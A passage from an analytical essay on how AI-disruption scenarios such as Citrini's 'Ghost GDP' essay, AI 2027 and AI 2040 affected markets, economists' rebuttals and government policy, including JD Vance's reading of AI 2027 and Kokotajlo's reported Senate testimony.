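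Citrini (2026) published a note called "Atoms vs Bits" 11 days before the essay. In it, Citrini explained that software companies' shares could fall without AI hurting their business, because "the threat of a threat was enough". Citrini also told readers that money was moving out of software and into physical assets such as power equipment and metals.

That advice raises the question of motive. Citrini sells research to investors, publishes lists of recommended trades and maintains its own index of investments. Its founder, James van Geelen, claimed that his portfolio had gained more than 200 percent since May 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. A firm in this position gains subscribers from a famous essay, and may benefit further if software shares fall. But this doesn't show that Citrini had bet against the companies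 it named. In another note earlier in the year, it had told readers that the broader American economy was solid and that the weakness in the job market was easing, which suggests that it was sincere in calling the essay a scenario.

An essay that moves prices isn't necessarily self-fulfilling. Merton's depositors ruined the bank directly by withdrawing their money, but selling DoorDash shares doesn't reduce the number of dinners the company delivers. Lower share prices could still have a slower effect through company boards. In Citrini's story, boards respond to a collapse in their share price by cutting staff and buying AI, so an essay that lowers share prices gives real boards a small push to do the same, though one Monday's fall is unlikely to have been enough.

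The funds that lend to software companies are more like Merton's bank. Most of them lock up investors' money for years, but Blue Owl was limiting withdrawals that week, so investors must have been asking for their money back. If a story about defaults persuades more investors to ask, a fund may have to sell good loans at low prices. Belief alone could do more to cause this than any other part of the scenario.

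### The rebuttals

Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, published a reply by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the essay. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises Flight's several objections.

Flight first looked at current data. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before, and surveys showed steady daily use of generative AI at work. These figures suggest that the crisis had not begun, but they are weak evidence against the scenario, in which such advertisements fall sharply only at the end of 2026. Citrini itself wrote in the last lines of the essay that the feedback loops had not started.

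His second objection is that the scenario omits a limit on automation, the price of computing. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power than companies now use, and the extra demand would push up its price. Companies would stop automating a task once it cost more to run on a computer than to give to a person. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show where that limit lies. In Citrini's example, an agent that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year, so the price of computing would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. The true gap is probably smaller, because subscriptions may be priced below cost and an agent may do only part of the manager's job. Even so, companies could lay off many workers before computing became too expensive.

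Citrini calls the output of AI "Ghost GDP", arguing that machines buy nothing, so the income from it never reaches shops. The most important objection, which Flight makes, is that machines have owners, who spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them.

In one of the essay's examples, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers have lost $30 million. If sales hold up, the company's AI suppliers have gained $15 million and its shareholders the other $15 million, so no income has disappeared. If workers would have spent 90 percent of the money within the year and the new recipients spend 50 percent, total spending falls by $12 million (40 percent of $30 million). If the recipients also spend 90 percent, total spending doesn't fall. They would have to spend almost nothing to produce the full effect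 that Citrini describes.

The economist Paul Krugman reached a similar conclusion in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepts that technology can destroy an industry quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops, but he cannot think of a case in which this caused a general economic crisis. He argues that if AI makes goods cheaper, people outside the affected industries have more left to spend. He allows an exception if the losers are deep in debt, because they would then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Krugman sees no evidence for this, but the second half of Citrini's essay argues for that exception, using software loans and mortgages. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the threatened companies and professionals owe, which economists can measure.

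A slower, less dramatic version of the scenario withstands these objections. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s. In such a period, total demand holds up and there is no crash, but most workers don't share in the gains. A government preparing for that would focus more on taxes and wages than on bank failures.

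### Martians and nervous investors

Krugman was more interested in why the essay had such an effect. He compared it to Orson Welles's October 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as news. In Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked because the Depression had just worsened and war was approaching. Investors in February 2026 were also nervous, about tariffs and a possible American attack on Iran, and on this reading their reaction to the essay is better evidence about their state of mind than about AI.

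Krugman's comparison may be even closer than he intended. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that the national panic of 1938 was largely a myth, which newspapers created from scattered reports of alarm. A telephone survey that night found that only about 2 percent of households were listening to Welles. Something similar may have happened with Citrini. A 1 percent fall is fairly ordinary for the S&P 500, but a market crash caused by an essay makes a much better story than a fall with several causes.

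### Reassurance from the White House

The American government also responded to the fall in share prices. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports that Bloomberg asked Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, about the essay. Yared dismissed it as "science fiction" and stressed the benefits of adopting AI, according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*.

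A comment of this kind shows only that officials know about a scenario. The scenario has more influence if its writers get to make their case to people in power, and more still if it changes a government decision. Reports of a scenario's success often treat awareness or access as if it were a change in policy.

Yared's remark may also have been meant to influence expectations. A government that fears a self-fulfilling panic has reason to sound calm whatever its economists believe, so its public reassurances are poor evidence of its private views.

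### Scenarios written inside government

GO-Science is part of the British government, so it already had access to officials, and it wrote its scenarios for them to test policies against. No published account seems to show a department changing a decision as a result. The closest candidate is the AI Safety Institute, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in October 2023, as the government was publishing GO-Science's early work on future risks for the AI Safety Summit. The scenarios may have strengthened the case for the Institute, but it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that spring, before the scenarios existed.

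The lack of published examples is only weak evidence that GO-Science's scenarios had no effect. Advice to British ministers is normally confidential, and a team that drops a bad proposal after testing it has little reason to say so. GO-Science also revised the scenarios in 2026, which suggests that some officials found the first set useful. It could show whether the scenarios changed policy by publishing a few cases that compare the policy before and after the exercise.

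There is better evidence from South Africa that scenarios can influence a government. In 1991 and 1992 Adam Kahane, a planner from Shell, led 22 politicians, businesspeople and academics through a scenario exercise at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town. In one of their four scenarios, named after Icarus, a popular new government spends heavily and the economy crashes within a few years. Trevor Manuel of the African National Congress took part and later became finance minister, with a reputation for caution about spending. He said afterwards that his policies did not come directly from Mont Fleur, but that a good deal in them went back to it. Foreign lenders and investors were pressing for the same caution, so it is uncertain how much the scenarios contributed. Still, the Mont Fleur case has a named participant, a decision he controlled and his own account of the connection, and no AI scenario has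 produced all three.

### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later he published an interview with Vice President JD Vance (Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance volunteered that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, though he had not listened to the podcast, and said that he worried about such things.

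Few scenarios are read by a vice president within two months of publication. Douthat then asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He hoped that the new pope, Leo XIV, would offer moral leadership that governments could not. His answer fits *AI 2027*, in which neither country dares to stop first. It also shows how a warning about a race can leave a reader more convinced that the race is unavoidable, although Vance had worried about China long before he read the scenario.

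Vance was more relaxed about work. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, when Douthat set existential risk aside to ask about other harms, Vance replied that bank tellers had kept their jobs when cash machines arrived. Citrini's essay cites the same example as the most popular argument against its scenario, and answers that the new jobs created by earlier machines all needed a person to do them. Slow Boring replies more simply that societies solve such problems only when someone works on them, and gives the example of house fires, which became less dangerous because governments created fire departments and building codes.

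There is no sign that *AI 2027* changed the administration's policy. In February 2025, before it came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In July, two months after the interview, the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which mainly promised lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. The plan did support research into understanding and controlling AI systems, a priority *AI 2027* shares. But many researchers had been asking for such support for years, so it can't be traced to one scenario.

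Vance has continued to express concern about AI in public. In September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his unease about some uses of the technology with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. That summer, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) had found it unclear how his views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce. A vice president has little formal power over policy, so even a complete change in Vance's views might not have changed it much.

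### From the page to a Senate hearing

Kokotajlo reportedly testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, two months after his group published *AI 2040*. A search found no official record or major news report of the hearing, so the date and content of his testimony are unconfirmed. If the hearing took place as reported, it gave him access to senators and time to make his argument and answer questions, but it would not show that any of them agreed with him. Committees often invite witnesses who contradict one another, and most hearings do not lead to a law.

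Kokotajlo has not claimed much success. He raised his odds for Plan A slightly over the summer, but only after the Hugging Face hack and the petition by AI company employees, so even that small increase is hard to attribute to the scenario.

A future law on tracking AI chips would be weak evidence of *AI 2040*'s influence. The scenario recommends such tracking, but Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips in May 2025, more than a year before the scenario appeared. A more convincing sign would be a proposal that is hard to find anywhere else, such as building each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them.
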